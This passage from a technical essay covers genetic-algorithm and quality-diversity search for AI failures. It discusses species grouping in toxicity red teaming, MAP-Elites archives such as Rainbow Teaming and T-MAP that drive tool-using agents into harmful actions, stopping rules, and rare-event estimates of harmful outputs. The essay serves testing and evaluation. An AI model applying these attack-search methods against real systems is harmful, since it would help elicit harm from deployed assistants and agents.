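Representative-based grouping gives every species a leader, its highest-scoring member, and a new prompt joins the species of the nearest leader if that leader is close enough. Density-based grouping links any two prompts within a set distance and treats a connected chain of them as one species. The program also requires a prompt to have a minimum number of neighbours before it can extend the chain. If a chain links A to B, B to C and C to D, all four prompts belong to the same species, however different A and D are.

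| Similarity | Grouping | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 21% |
| Embeddings | Representative | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Inference model | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| Inference model | Representative | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| None | No species | 0.60 | – | – |

Density-based grouping looks better than representative-based grouping in both cases, but ten runs are too few to establish that. Its estimated advantage was 0.050 with embeddings (95 per cent interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with the inference model (−0.004 to 0.315), and both intervals include zero. The paper gives no interval for the comparison with the search without species, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.80 is only suggestive.

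The third row makes it doubtful that separate species produced the high scores. In that configuration, almost every grouped prompt belonged to a single species, yet it tied for the highest fitness. Among other differences between the configurations, the representative-based version moves surplus prompts into storage and never uses them as parents again, while the density-based version discards nothing. That difference, or chance, could explain the result just as well as the grouping could.

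Grouping prompts into species also did not keep the best ones varied. The semantic diversity of the top 50 fell during the search in every configuration, and neither grouping method consistently slowed the decline. More species did not mean more variety among the top prompts.

The two searches differed most clearly in the topics of their highest-scoring prompts. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, embeddings with density-based grouping produced 21 species covering 20 topics. The inference model with the same grouping produced 70 prompts that belonged to no species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single one of the 50 starting prompts. Both searches had a median fitness of 0.80, so comparing medians alone would not have revealed this difference.

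Shelar and Desell had seen the cause in an earlier trial on 3,139 saved prompts. With density-based grouping, 1.7 per cent of grouped prompts were off-topic for their species with embeddings and 80.6 per cent with the inference model. Even when they adjusted the threshold so that both measures linked about 0.5 per cent of all pairs, the largest species held 96 per cent of grouped prompts with the inference model and 14 per cent with embeddings. The difference therefore did not arise because the inference model found more pairs similar. A few mistaken links between topics are enough to join everything into one chain. With representative-based grouping, where chains cannot form, 6.6 per cent of grouped prompts were off-topic with the inference model.

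### An archive with one place for each kind of test

Quality-diversity search keeps the best test of each kind. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The tester names a few properties that a test or its result can have, and divides each into ranges or categories. Every combination is a cell, and each cell holds one test. The program then repeats four steps:

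1. It picks a parent from the filled cells and mutates it, sometimes after crossover with another.
2. It runs the new test and records the score.
3. It works out which cell the new test belongs to.
4. It stores the test if the cell is empty or the new score is higher than the stored one. Otherwise it discards the test.

Suppose the tester of the refund assistant chooses two properties, the customer's mood and the grounds for the refund, which together give six cells. The table shows the first seven conversations, each scored from 0 to 12.

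| Test | Mood | Grounds | Score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angry | Late delivery | 5 | Stores it in an empty cell |
| 2 | Angry | Late delivery | 7 | Replaces test 1 |
| 3 | Calm | Earlier promise | 4 | Stores it in an empty cell |
| 4 | Angry | Late delivery | 6 | Discards it |
| 5 | Calm | Damaged goods | 3 | Stores it in an empty cell |
| 6 | Calm | Earlier promise | 8 | Replaces test 3 |
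| 7 | Calm | Late delivery | 9 | Stores it in an empty cell |

The archive now looks like this:

| | Late delivery | Damaged goods | Earlier promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 7 (test 2) | empty | empty |
| Calm | 9 (test 7) | 3 (test 5) | 8 (test 6) |

A search that kept the four highest-scoring tests would keep tests 7, 6, 2 and 4. Two of these have an angry customer and a late delivery, and none are about damaged goods. The archive drops test 4 (score 6) and keeps test 5 (score 3) because test 5 is the only one of its kind.

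Suppose also that test 7 is a copy of test 2 in which mutation changed the customer's mood to calm. Whatever made test 2 promising works even better with a calm customer. The main argument for searching all the cells together, instead of running six separate searches, is that a partial solution in one cell can be the starting point for another.

The number of cells has to suit the budget. With six cells, 1,000 conversations allow about 167 per cell. If the tester adds five on/off properties, there are 192 cells and only about five conversations for each, which is too few for a proper search. Noise is also a bigger problem than in an ordinary population with one elite, because the elite in any cell can have a lucky score that blocks better tests. The tester therefore has to re-test every elite.

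### From road tests to language models and agents

DeepHyperion applied MAP-Elites to neural network testing in 2021. The cells of its grid, or feature map, are defined by properties that people can understand, and the map shows which combinations of properties make the network fail. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used DeepHyperion to generate roads for three lane-keeping networks. Their properties described both the road and how the car drove on it. Roads with similar values shared a cell, which kept the tool from reporting one failure over and over. Each cell also showed how often its tests failed, so the map could distinguish a combination that nearly always caused failures from one that did so once.

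Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, did the same for prompts. It arranges them by kind of harm and style of attack. To fill a cell, the program mutates a successful prompt from elsewhere in the archive by having a language model rewrite it to fit that cell's harm and style.

Later designs differ mainly in what the cells describe. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) defines 216 cells by two genes with six values each and six ranges of prompt length. The search ran for up to 30 generations of 30 prompts against each of four models and filled only 36 cells. All the prompts contained the same placeholder request, so the two genes may have largely determined prompt length, making most cells impossible to fill.

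The scores were also coarse, because the judge only looked for typical refusal phrases. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the same middling score of 0.4 on every kind of attack. Since a stored prompt is replaced only by one with a higher score, the first prompt to reach 0.4 in a cell stayed there for the rest of the run, and the search could make no further progress. The archive design is clear and easy to copy, but one author's small experiment on models that are now old is little evidence of how well it works.

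*T-MAP* (2026) extends archives to agents that use tools such as email, a file system or a web browser. Its archive has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles. The judge rates what the agent did on four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls failed, it did part of the harm, or it did all of it. A run with a higher level replaces the one in the cell. On a tie, the judge compares the two runs and keeps the one that came closer to the intended harm, which avoids the standstill in Mitra's archive.

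*T-MAP* sent 300 prompts to an agent based on GPT-5 mini in each of five tool environments. By the end, 57.8 per cent of cells on average held a prompt that led to completed harm, compared with 32.5 per cent for a search in the style of Rainbow Teaming. The main difference was that *T-MAP* also used a language model to analyse why earlier runs succeeded or failed, and recorded which tool calls tended to work after which others.

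A full archive can still hold one failure many times. The paper notes that an attacker could fill most of the cells by presenting the same sequence of tool calls in different styles, so it also counts the distinct sequences that completed a harmful task. It finds 21.8 per environment for *T-MAP* and 12.8 for the search modelled on Rainbow Teaming. About 37 of *T-MAP*'s 64 cells held a completed attack, so on average at least 15 of them must have used the same sequence as another cell.

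### Who decides that two failures are different?

With MAP-Elites, the tester decides which failures count as different by choosing the properties before the search begins. The archive doesn't separate failures that differ only in other ways. Suppose a calm customer who mentions an earlier promise can get the assistant either to promise a forbidden refund or to reveal another customer's address. Both failures belong in the same cell, so the program keeps only the one that scores higher. Adding a third property, the rule the assistant broke, would separate them. It generally helps if at least one property describes the response rather than the test. A tester should also log every failure, including those the archive discards.

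Species and novelty scores need no named categories, but they rely on a similarity measure to determine which failures are different, and that measure is harder to inspect than a list of categories. In Shelar and Desell's experiment, a tester who used the inference model would have got species that were four-fifths off-topic, and could not have detected this from the fitness scores.

Differences in wording are a particularly weak guide to whether failures differ. *T-MAP* compares its method with four simpler ones. The average similarity in meaning between the prompts in the final archive was 0.52 for all four, but the number of distinct harmful tool sequences they found ranged from 1.2 to 12.8. Part of that range reflects how often each method succeeded at all, but the similarity score reflected none of it. Overlap in wording was misleading, because the search modelled on Rainbow Teaming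 had the most repetitive prompts of the five methods but found more distinct sequences than the other three simple ones.

Counting sequences of actions has the opposite weakness, because it can count the same failure more than once. For example, an agent that lists the files in a folder before deleting them produces a different sequence from one that deletes them straight away. The count is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of different failures found.

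A more reliable way is to compare what each failure depends on. In the refund example, the tester can take one failing scenario and change its 20 features one at a time. The promise disappears for 12 of the changes and remains for the other 8. After these 20 conversations, the tester can see that all 135 failures in the log share the same 12 settings and file them as one. If an assistant fails only some of the time, the tester needs several conversations for each feature, as when shrinking the failing tests described earlier. For cases with too many features to test this way, Sorokin and colleagues point to work that fits decision trees to the test results, which yields rules such as "fails when the bend is sharp". These rules are only as general as the failures used to fit the tree, so a tree fitted to the parking system's 429 clumped failures would describe only those clumps.

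Repairing the system gives further evidence about which failures share a cause. If the company corrects the assistant's instructions to stop one failure and then re-runs the others, those that also stop probably had the same cause. The repair has to be narrow, because a broad one, such as an instruction never to discuss refunds, would stop every refund failure whatever the causes were.

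## When should the search stop, and what does it mean if it found nothing?

A search for further failures has no natural end. If the refund search has logged three different failures, the assistant may or may not have a fourth. Most programs therefore stop by a rule: when the budget runs out, when they find the first failure, or when the scores haven't improved for long enough.

### Patience and the smallest gain that counts

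Patience is the number of generations in a row without improvement after which the search stops. The program records the best score so far. If a new generation's best score beats that record by more than a minimum gain, δ, the program updates the record and resets a counter to zero. Otherwise it adds one to the counter, and it stops when the counter reaches the patience.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* uses a δ of 10^−6 for scores between 0 and 1, so practically any gain counts. The refund judge gives whole-number grades from 0 to 12, so every δ below 1 has the same effect. A larger δ makes sense when the scores are noisy, because a tiny gain may be luck.

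The program should compare each generation with the record, not with the previous generation. Suppose the best score rises by 0.004 per generation and δ is 0.01. No generation gains enough on the previous one, so the counter would run out while the search was still improving steadily. If the program compares with the record instead, every third generation counts as an improvement, because the gain has reached 0.012.

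If each generation has the same chance p of an improvement, independently of the others, the search stops before the next improvement with probability

(1 − p)^patience.

| Chance of improvement per generation | Stops too early, patience 10 | Stops too early, patience 50 | Patience needed to bring this below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.00001 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 299 |

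These figures are for one improvement. If a run still needs three improvements, each with a 5 per cent chance per generation, the probability that it stops before finding all three is 0.21, even with a patience of 50 generations.

The tester doesn't know p and can't reliably estimate it from earlier generations, because it usually falls as the search advances. In the refund example, a mutated child's chance of beating its parent falls from 20 per cent when the parent has six critical settings right to 2.8 per cent when it has eleven. With six children per generation, all from the best parent, the chance of an improvement per generation falls from 74 per cent to 16 per cent. A patience that suits the quick gains at the start is therefore too short near the end.

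Waiting longer doesn't rule out further improvement either. After 59 generations without improvement, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a constant chance of improvement of 5 per cent or more per generation, but a 1 per cent chance is still quite possible.

### Stalled, uniform or finished

When the best score stalls, the population may still be varied, in which case crossover can still produce new combinations. The population may also have become uniform, or the search may already have found the best possible test. The best score is flat in all three cases, so the tester has to measure something else to tell them apart.

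Kenneth De Jong proposed a measure of uniformity in his 1975 dissertation. He counted a gene as converged when 95 per cent of the population share the same value, which means at least 48 individuals in a population of 50. But even if all the parents are identical, a mutation rate of 0.05 changes each gene in 5 per cent of the children on average, so only about 11 of the 20 genes will pass this test in a typical generation. It is therefore better to apply the test to the parents, before mutation.

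Another option is to count the genes at which two scenarios differ. This count averages 10 in a random population and 1.9 among mutated children of identical parents. Some programs use the gap between the best and the average score instead, but quite different scenarios can have similar scores.

Early versions of *ToxSearch* converged prematurely. With a fixed population size, they quickly settled on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. The published version lets the population grow, and its elite includes every prompt that scores at least 70 per cent of the highest score so far. Because the number of places isn't limited, a cluster of near-duplicates can't push out prompts on other topics. The paper gives no figures for the earlier versions, so it is hard to tell how much the change helped.

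A uniform population can still improve. If all 50 refund scenarios have the same 11 settings right, mutation has a 76 per cent chance of fixing the last one in each generation. But suppose they all have the same nine right, and scenarios with 10 or 11 right score lower. Mutation then has to make the triple fix discussed earlier, which has a chance of 1 in 12,700 per child, or 0.4 per cent per generation. A patience of 50 generations would end the search too early 82 per cent of the time. Reducing that risk to 5 per cent would take about 760 generations, or 38,000 conversations. Random search needs only about 12,300 for the same confidence, so the tester would do better to abandon this population than to wait for it.

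A program can recognise the best possible test only if it knows the maximum score, such as 12 out of 12. A toxicity score of 0.73 doesn't show whether 0.8 is possible. Rudolph's theorem doesn't help, because it guarantees that a search with a saved best test will succeed eventually but doesn't limit how long that will take. In their first experiment with species, Shelar and Desell called the gains strong evidence of better search but "not definitive evidence of convergence", and wanted longer runs to see whether new toxic regions would keep emerging.

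### What existing programs do at a stall

Patience measured in generations means little without the number of tests per generation. The table converts four stopping rules into numbers of tests or, for the toxicity searches, numbers of attempts to write a new prompt. Many of those attempts produce invalid prompts.

| Search | Generations without improvement | Approximate tests or attempts | Response |
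|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent-software tester | 100 | 5,000 | Stop |
| GenAttack | 100 | 600 | Make mutations rarer and smaller |
| *ToxSearch* | 5 | 110 to 180 | Choose more varied parents |
| ToxSearch-S, for one species | 7 | up to 250 | Stop using that species |

The first row comes from *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (Weiss, Amram and colleagues, 2025), which looks for bugs in programs whose parts run at the same time, where a failure may need an unusual combination of delays. Its genetic algorithm has a population of 50, tournaments of size 4 and one elite, and is set to stop after 100 generations without improvement. But the largest budget was 3,900 tests, or 78 generations, so this rule could never have ended a run.

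In practice, Weiss and colleagues used a fixed budget. Over 50 runs on each of 17 bugs, the genetic algorithm's average probability of triggering the bug rose from 0.24 with 500 tests to 0.46 with 3,900. A patience setting that never takes effect is harmless, but a reader who sees it listed may assume that the runs stopped because they had converged.

When the toxicity searches stall, they change direction by choosing parents differently. *ToxSearch* normally pairs one elite parent with one from outside the elite. If the best score hasn't changed for five generations, it takes both parents from outside the elite. In *Incremental Speciation*, after five generations without a gain, the program takes one parent from each of three randomly chosen species.

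ToxSearch-S also has a counter for each species. The counter goes up when the species has supplied parents without improving its own best score. When it reaches seven, the program freezes the species, so that it no longer supplies parents. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) uses the same limit and lets frozen species breed again only when no active ones remain.

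Seven tries in a row without improvement is a short wait before freezing a species. If a species has a 5 per cent chance of improving on each try, the program will freeze it before its next improvement 70 per cent of the time. The risk of freezing it too early drops below 5 per cent only if its chance of improving is about 35 per cent or more. But freezing a species by mistake does less harm than stopping the whole search by mistake, because the other species use the rest of the budget.

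The three versions respond differently when the best score has stalled and the average score is falling. *ToxSearch* and *Incremental Speciation* concentrate on the strongest prompts, while the distributed version mixes species. Either response could be right, because the average may be falling because the children differ too much from the prompts that work, but the best score may have stalled because they don't differ enough.

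### Restarting, carrying on or stopping at the first failure

A stalled search can also restart from a new random population, keeping the failures it has already logged. Suppose a run of 10 generations finds the refund fault half the time, and the unsuccessful runs have become so uniform that another 10 generations would find it in only one in ten of them. With a budget of 20 generations, continuing gives a total chance of 0.55 and restarting gives 0.75. But a restart repeats the early generations. If the fault instead takes at least 12 generations to reach, two runs of 10 will never find it. This is a reason to restart when the population has become uniform rather than after a fixed number of generations.

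Some evidence on how long to wait before a restart comes from graph problems, not AI testing. Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2026), in *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, keep 20 candidate solutions, which a neural network improves step by step. A separate counter for each candidate tracks how many steps have passed without improvement. When the count reaches a set limit, a second network replaces that candidate with a new one. Early in the run the second network favours candidates unlike recent ones, and later it favours good ones.

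They tried four values of patience on graphs with 700 to 800 nodes. The maximum cut task is to split the nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The maximum independent set task is to choose as many nodes as possible with no links among them.

| Patience in steps | Maximum cut | Maximum independent set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24,254 | 45.11 |
| 500 | 24,266 | 45.38 |
| 1,000 | 24,266 | 45.37 |
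| 5,000 | 24,256 | 45.19 |

The middle values worked best, and the best and worst results differed by about 0.05 per cent on the first problem and 0.6 per cent on the second. But all margins are small on these problems. A specialised program for maximum cut reached 24,236, so a poor choice of patience would have given up about a third of the lead over it. Garmendia and colleagues suggest a patience roughly equal to the number of nodes. I wouldn't apply that rule to conversations, where each step takes far more computation and the scores are noisy, but a tester seems to need only the right order of magnitude for patience.

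In a second experiment, every version had five minutes per problem.

| Problem | No restarts | Random restarts | Restarts by the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cut, random graphs | 24,232 | 24,270 | 24,275 |
| Maximum cut, harder graphs | 31,546.0 | 31,547.6 | 31,548.0 |
| Independent set, random graphs | 45.19 | 45.29 | 45.44 |
| Independent set, harder graphs | 40.67 | 40.75 | 41.44 |

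Plain random restarts produced almost nine-tenths of the gain on maximum cut with random graphs, but only a tenth on the hardest independent-set problems, where the choice of new candidates accounted for the rest. The differences in the second row are about as large as the variation between runs.

Setting a fixed number of tests lets a tester predict how much computing a search will need and compare two methods fairly, but it can stop a search that is still improving. The budget should count tests rather than hours, because the number of tests that fit in an hour depends on the equipment. When Shelar and Desell spread a search of 1,000 evaluations over four parallel workers, it finished 3.2 times as fast, with no significant difference in the best score. Under the same time limit, the parallel version could have run about three times as many tests.

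Stopping at the first failure makes sense when the only question is whether the system fails at all, for example before a release. This rule saves the most money on the systems that fail most easily, but it finds only the failure that was easiest to reach.

It also complicates comparisons between methods. Suppose a method finds a failure after 100 tests in two runs out of ten, and uses up its 1,000 tests without finding one in the other eight. The median for successful runs is 100 tests, but across all ten runs the method used (2 × 100 + 8 × 1,000)/2 = 4,100 tests per failure found. The query counts for GenAttack and ZOO were medians over successful runs only, which helped ZOO most, since it succeeded on only 18 per cent of the large pictures.

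### What an empty result shows

A search may use its whole budget without finding a failure. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) considers this situation in fuzzing, which is automated testing with very many generated inputs. He asks what assurance a campaign gives if it exposes no bugs, and when testers can safely stop with a reasonable remaining risk.

For random search there is a clean answer. If the true failure rate is p, all n independent tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

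p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 random tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent. The refund fault, at 1 in 4,096 or 0.024 per cent, is well below that limit. The limit also applies only to failures that the judge would have detected.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. The refund scenarios were generated with coin tosses, which don't reflect how real customers behave. If each of the 12 critical settings occurs in 80 per cent of real conversations, independently of the others, the fault affects 0.8^12 = 6.9 per cent of them, or about 1 in 15. A limit of 0.3 per cent for coin-toss scenarios, though correct, would then be almost useless to the company.

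A genetic algorithm's 1,000 tests give no such limit, because each generation depends on the scores of the one before. If the score is deceptive, 900 of the tests may involve angry customers when the fault only appears with a calm one. Only the 50 tests in the random first generation are independent, and if they find no failure, the upper limit is 5.8 per cent. Restarts help a little. Five planned runs of four generations include 250 independent tests in total, which lowers the limit to 1.2 per cent if none of them finds a failure.

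The share of failures in a guided search is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. In the earlier example, 54 per cent of the conversations in each late generation ended in the forbidden promise, but only 0.024 per cent of random scenarios produce that fault. The higher figure depends on the mutation rate and how early the search found the fault.

**Estimates from new discoveries.** Fuzzing researchers have tried to learn more from a campaign by counting every new behaviour it finds, not only failures. *STADS* (2018) treats kinds of program behaviour as species sampled by a biologist. If m tests have passed since the last new species, a simple estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal another is 1/m. In one campaign that had found no crashes, the estimate after 100 hours was about 2 × 10^−8, because about 50 million tests had passed since the last new species.

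The estimate jumps whenever something new appears, and averaging it over more discoveries increases its bias. *STADS* argues that nearly all the information about undiscovered species (here, kinds of behaviour) lies in the rare ones already found. A common way to estimate the chance that the next test shows a new species is to divide the number of species seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds of behaviour each appeared once in 1,000 random conversations, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about 1.2 per cent. Most new behaviour is harmless, so the chance of a new failure should be lower.

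Guiding the search also makes these estimates less reliable. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk when fuzzers use feedback from earlier tests. Fuzzing researchers call the underlying problem adaptive bias, meaning that the search changes what it samples as it learns. Ordinary genetic algorithms lack the statistical guarantees that some designers have built into the search itself, as Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) set out to do in *Part-X*.

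An empty guided search can still be informative if the tester knows how often it finds faults of a given kind. One way to learn this is to plant known faults in copies of the assistant and run the search on each copy. Suppose it finds 80 per cent of the planted faults, and the tester thought beforehand that the real assistant had an even chance of containing one like them. After an empty search, that chance falls to

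(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

Random search finds the refund fault with probability 0.22, so an empty random search would lower the probability that such a fault exists only to 0.44. An empty guided search can therefore be better evidence that a fault is absent, even though it doesn't measure how often failures occur. This comparison depends on the planted faults resembling the real ones, which nobody can check in advance.

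### Searching for failures and measuring their rate

Weiss and colleagues call their goal bug amplification: finding the inputs that make a bug appear most often. They then re-run the chosen tests far beyond the search budget to measure how often each one fails. This gives a sound failure rate for each chosen test, but not the rate across all the tests a user might run.

Importance sampling can measure that wider rate while still favouring dangerous cases. The tester draws tests from a distribution q in which failures are common, and then corrects for the distortion. If p(x) is the probability of test x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the sample, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then after k tests

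estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

Suppose the return deadline has passed in 10 per cent of real conversations, and the tester raises this to 50 per cent. Each failure where the deadline has passed then gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each failure where it hasn't gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 1,000 test conversations produce 20 failures where the deadline has passed and one where it hasn't, the raw failure rate is 2.1 per cent, but the estimated rate in real conversations is (20 × 0.2 + 1.8)/1,000 = 0.58 per cent.

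The correction needs both probabilities, and q must give every possible failure a realistic chance. With feature genes, a program could in principle calculate each child's probability from the selection, crossover and mutation settings. But if every scenario in the population is identical and a failing scenario differs from them at 12 genes, the failing scenario's weight is about six billion, and the search will almost never draw it. The estimate would be zero in nearly every run and far too high in the rest. When a language model rewrites the prompts, the tester usually can't calculate q.

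In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's answers to a fixed question. They first show why one answer per question is not enough by asking five open models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to evade safety training.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, most likely answer only | Questions with at least one in 10,000 answers |
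|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A search that runs each prompt once would record most of these questions as safe. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the results. Their estimates match those from plain sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 answers would include a harmful one only 5 per cent of the time at that probability. The plain-sampling estimates used for comparison are also rough at that level, since 10,000 answers contain one harmful answer on average.

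The method requires the probabilities that both versions assign to each answer, so it doesn't work through a chat window. Its result also applies only to the exact wording tested. Ordinary rewrites of a question changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. However, Angell and colleagues could use the estimates for a whole set to predict average and worst-case harm on new questions.

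Multilevel splitting looks more like a genetic algorithm. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe how it breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. The program draws a random population and notes what share reaches a first score level. It discards the rest, copies the survivors to refill the population, and changes the copies at random before moving to the next level. In the refund example, with levels at 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12 correct settings, the shares are

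0.387 × 0.189 × 0.264 × 0.165 × 0.077 ≈ 1/4,096.

Even the rarest step happens one time in 13. Unlike in a genetic algorithm, the random changes must preserve the original distribution among tests above the current level. For coin-toss scenarios, the program can flip a few genes and accept the result whenever it stays at or above the level, with no preference for higher scores. It also records the share at every level, which a genetic algorithm doesn't need. With 200 scenarios per level, the five levels take 1,000 conversations if each copy changes only once, and reliable results usually take more.

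Parulekar and Liu estimated how often very small language models would choose a particular next token, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over input texts often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found a text that triggered them. Their splitting method, which works on the model's internal activations, generally had less bias than the best earlier method. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily, as they might be in a cautious safety audit.

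In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, with no extra training. They periodically move the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare failure. Like Angell and colleagues, they estimate the probability of failure over answers, whereas a genetic algorithm searches over prompts.

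A tester who has only a chat window could split a budget of 1,000 conversations, using 700 for the genetic algorithm and 300 for scenarios drawn at random from records of real customers. If none of the 300 fails, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate among such customers is below about 1 per cent, whatever the genetic algorithm found. If a random scenario is later used as a parent, its descendants are part of the search and can't count towards the 300.

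## Does a genetic algorithm find more failures than simpler methods?

Whether a genetic algorithm finds more failures depends heavily on the method it is compared with. In published comparisons on driving systems, classifiers and language models, genetic algorithms usually find more failures than random search, but they often do worse than greedy searches or closely related algorithms. In the refund example, flipping the 20 features one at a time is a stronger alternative than random search. If the judge counts correct settings, this method finds the fault within 21 conversations, without a population.

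### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tests, including any run before the official start. Suppose a tester tries ten settings of the genetic algorithm on the refund assistant, at 1,000 conversations each, and then finds the fault with the best setting in another 1,000. That took 11,000 conversations, and random search would have found the fault 93 per cent of the time with that many. If the tester reuses the best setting on 20 later assistants, tuning adds only 500 conversations to each search.

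The methods being compared must also use the same encoding and the same judge. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, ran one genetic algorithm with three lists of permitted replacement words, each with its own filters. The target was BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to classify business reviews as positive or negative. The attack succeeded on 38, 62 and 89 per cent of the reviews, depending on the list. With any one list, the best rival method was at most 13 percentage points ahead of the genetic algorithm. A paper that introduces a new search method together with a looser word list can therefore report a large improvement that comes entirely from the list. Yoo and colleagues found this kind of confusion in the TextFooler paper, which compared its greedy attack with a genetic algorithm that used a different filter for meaning.

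One run of each method proves little, because a genetic algorithm makes random choices throughout. After many independent runs, an effect size describes how far apart the methods are. The Vargha–Delaney measure takes every possible pair made up of one run of each method and calculates

A = share of pairs in which the first method did better + half the share of ties.

A value of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means that every run of the first method beat every run of the second. A p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, because it also depends on the number of runs. With enough runs, even a trivial difference produces a small p-value, while a few runs can't produce a very small one however large the difference is. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to split the ten results into two groups of five, so the lowest two-sided p-value that the usual rank test (Mann–Whitney)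 can produce is 2/252 = 0.0079.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions, provided they never repeat a test. A case with three scenarios, A, B and C, shows why. An assistant passes or fails each scenario, so there are eight possible assistants. Suppose a method runs two tests, starting with A. Four of the eight assistants fail A, and two of the other four fail whichever scenario the method tries next. The method therefore finds a failure in six of the eight assistants. Choosing the second scenario based on the first result doesn't change this total, because the result for A doesn't help predict the results for B or C.

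For the refund assistant, the average would cover every way of assigning scores to 1,048,576 scenarios. In almost all of these the scores have no pattern, so a scenario with 11 correct settings is no more promising than any other. Scores from real systems have more of a pattern, because changing one feature of a conversation usually changes the assistant's behaviour a little or not at all. A method that uses earlier scores can exploit this pattern. The theorems therefore allow a genetic algorithm to beat random search on every system a tester will meet.

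The theorems do rule out a method that is best for every problem. Every method relies on some assumption and does badly where that assumption is false. Single-point crossover, for example, assumes that related genes are next to each other. So if a genetic algorithm beats simpler methods when the tests are roads, that is only weak evidence that it will beat them when the tests are conversations. The theorems also count only distinct tests, so a genetic algorithm that keeps repeating tests does worse, averaged over all problems, than a random search that avoids repeats.

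### Driving simulators

AV-Fuzzer, which Guanpeng Li and colleagues published in 2020, evolves the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles to reduce the safety margin of a car driven by Apollo, Baidu's driving software. It found five distinct kinds of safety violation, while the rival methods found at most two. But AV-Fuzzer also restarts from very different scenarios and runs an extra local search around promising ones. The comparison tested only complete tools, so the restarts could explain the extra kinds of violation just as well as the genetic algorithm could.

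Moghadam and colleagues make algorithms easier to compare by giving four new search algorithms the same encoding, fitness function and starting population. Their tool, Deeper, searches for roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane. The four algorithms are a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm and two evolution strategies, one in which parents compete with their children for places in the next generation and one in which only the children survive. They compared these with an earlier version of Deeper based on NSGA-II and with four tools from a 2021 competition, at least three of which also use genetic algorithms.

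One experiment gave each run five hours, set no speed limit for the car, and repeated each search five times. The other gave each run two hours, limited the car to 70 km/h, and repeated each search ten times. The table shows the published test statistics converted to the Vargha–Delaney measure. Values above 0.5 mean Deeper's genetic algorithm found more failures than the method it was compared with.

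| Rival of the genetic algorithm | Five hours | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, parents can survive | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Evolution strategy, only children survive | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Particle swarm | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Earlier Deeper (NSGA-II) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Frenetic | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| GABExploit | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GABExplore | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Swat | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With five hours, every run of the first evolution strategy found more failures than any run of any other tool, and the strategy found at least twice as many as the best competition tool. With two hours, the genetic algorithm was ahead of the first evolution strategy in 74 per cent of pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm were hard to tell apart in both experiments.

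The two evolution strategies differ in whether parents can survive, and with five hours the version that lets them survive won every pairing. The survival rule may not be the whole explanation, because the strategies also produce different numbers of children per generation, 30 against 100. In the longer experiment, these details made more difference than the choice between a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm.

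The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The five-hour p-values for the winning strategy are all 0.0079, the lowest possible with five runs. Nine tools make 36 pairwise comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value of 0.0014 or less. No result from five runs could meet that threshold. Doubling the number of failures is still a large effect.

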